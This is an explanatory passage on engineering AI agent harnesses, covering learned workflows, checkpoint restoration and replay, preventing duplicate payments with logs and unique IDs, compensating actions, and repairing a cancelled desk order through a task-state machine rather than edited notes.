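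Feedback from running the workflow was essential. On finance queries, the initial workflow's answers scored 0.21 and the revised workflow's scored 0.73, after a search that took about 15 hours. Across all four domains, the finished workflows took twice as long per query as ReAct (22.8 seconds versus 11.4). None of the tasks needed more than about six tool calls.

FlowScout does not need a hand-written workflow structure, but people must supply correct logs and answers. It also learns by running real tools many times. This is harmless for weather lookups, but a purchasing agent would need a simulated supplier to avoid placing real orders.

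### Checkpoints, replay and repeated payments

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a run's state, such as the messages, the task record and any files the agent has edited. Restoring it returns these to their earlier condition, which is enough to repair the run if the fault arose after the checkpoint was saved and affected only what it covers.

After restoring an earlier state, the harness can replay the recorded actions, which will repeat the failure if the bad action is among them. It can also let the model choose again, but this helps only if the model is likely to choose differently. If the model repeats the mistake with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, $n$ attempts all fail with probability $q^n$.

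If the checkpoint comes before the agent made its plan and each attempt fails with probability $q = 0.4$, five attempts all fail only 1% of the time. If the bad plan is already in the saved messages, $q$ might be 0.95, and five attempts all fail 77% of the time. The harness therefore has to restart from before the bad plan or remove it from the messages, and in either case give the agent new information that makes it less likely to choose the same plan again.

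Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new mistakes. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint while the deposit on the desks is unpaid. The agent pays the $500, then makes an unrelated mistake, and the harness restores the checkpoint. The task record again lists the deposit as unpaid, so the agent pays it a second time. The agent may have reasoned correctly from a record that was wrong. A double payment can also happen without a checkpoint if the first payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost and the harness tries again.

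To prevent this, the harness can log outside actions in a file that stays unchanged when the run is restored, writing one entry before each action and another after it. If the log shows an attempt without a result, the harness should query the payment service about that attempt before doing anything else. Each payment should also carry a unique ID, so that a service that supports such IDs can detect a repeated request and return the original receipt. The ID has to be assigned to the step and stay the same on every attempt. In the procurement experiment, the work order number changed with each request, so an ID based on it would have let the second payment through.

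If the payment should never have happened, the agent needs *compensation*, a new action that offsets the earlier one. Examples include getting a refund and restoring a renamed account's old name. Compensation can fail or be incomplete. The supplier may keep a fee, and nothing can offset a confidential email that somebody has already read.

### The cancelled desks, repaired both ways

Suppose the office has a budget of $10,000 and the desks cost $6,000, including the $500 deposit that the agent has already paid. The user then cancels the desks, but the agent's notes still contain this:

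> Desks: order when the final quote arrives. Delivery on Friday, so book the freight elevator. Budget left: $4,000.

A person could edit the first sentence to "Desks: cancelled, do not order." The agent would probably stop trying to order desks. But the notes would still list a delivery on Friday and $4,000 in the budget, so the agent might book the elevator, or reject a $5,000 purchase of chairs as too expensive. In the file-lock experiment, correcting a stated fact had almost no effect when the old plan remained. The person would have to find and correct every sentence that depended on the order. The notes also don't mention the deposit, so the agent has no reminder to ask for it back.

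With a task-state machine, the person or a program instead changes the status of the desk order to CANCELLED and records the user's message as the reason. A program can then recompute the budget as $9,500, or $10,000 once the supplier returns the deposit. If the outside-action log links the deposit to the desk order, a rule can add a new step to request a refund. An enforcement gate blocks any further attempt to order the desks.

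The elevator booking is harder to repair. The desk order was its prerequisite, so the booking's status becomes BLOCKED and stays that way, because nobody will ever complete the order. The chairs may also need the elevator, so the program can't determine whether to cancel the booking too or just remove the prerequisite, and somebody has to decide.

Changing the field doesn't change the old notes, so the agent might still tell the user that the desks will arrive on Friday. The harness should therefore change the field first and then rewrite the notes from it. This makes changing the right field especially important. If the user had cancelled the chairs instead, the gate would block a legitimate order for desks.

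### Which repairs last

An edited note works only while it stays in the prompt and the model keeps following it. A status field lasts until a program or person changes it, even if the harness shortens the prompt or switches to another model. Restoring an old checkpoint can still erase it, so the cancellation should also be in a log that restoring doesn't touch.

The field is also easier to test. An engineer can cancel the desk order, try to place it, and confirm that the gate blocks it. This test takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time. To test the edited note, the engineer has to sample the agent's behavior many times. The engineer also has to sample to find out how the agent responds when the gate blocks an order.

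Neither repair by itself helps with the next project. The underlying fault was presumably that nothing updated the record when the user cancelled, and a rule that updates it would carry over to other projects. Edits made with Vis-CoT or Deep Interaction likewise apply only to the current problem, unless somebody turns them into rules or training data. FlowScout's revisions last longer. When Hao and colleagues replaced all the finance tools with unfamiliar ones, the workflow's answer score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, and with two other models it was 0.72.

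When a repair is kept for later runs, any errors it introduces also recur. The rules that made 26 correct diagnoses wrong would keep doing the same to similar ones until somebody noticed. Before keeping a repair, an operator should therefore rerun tasks that used to succeed as well as the one that failed.
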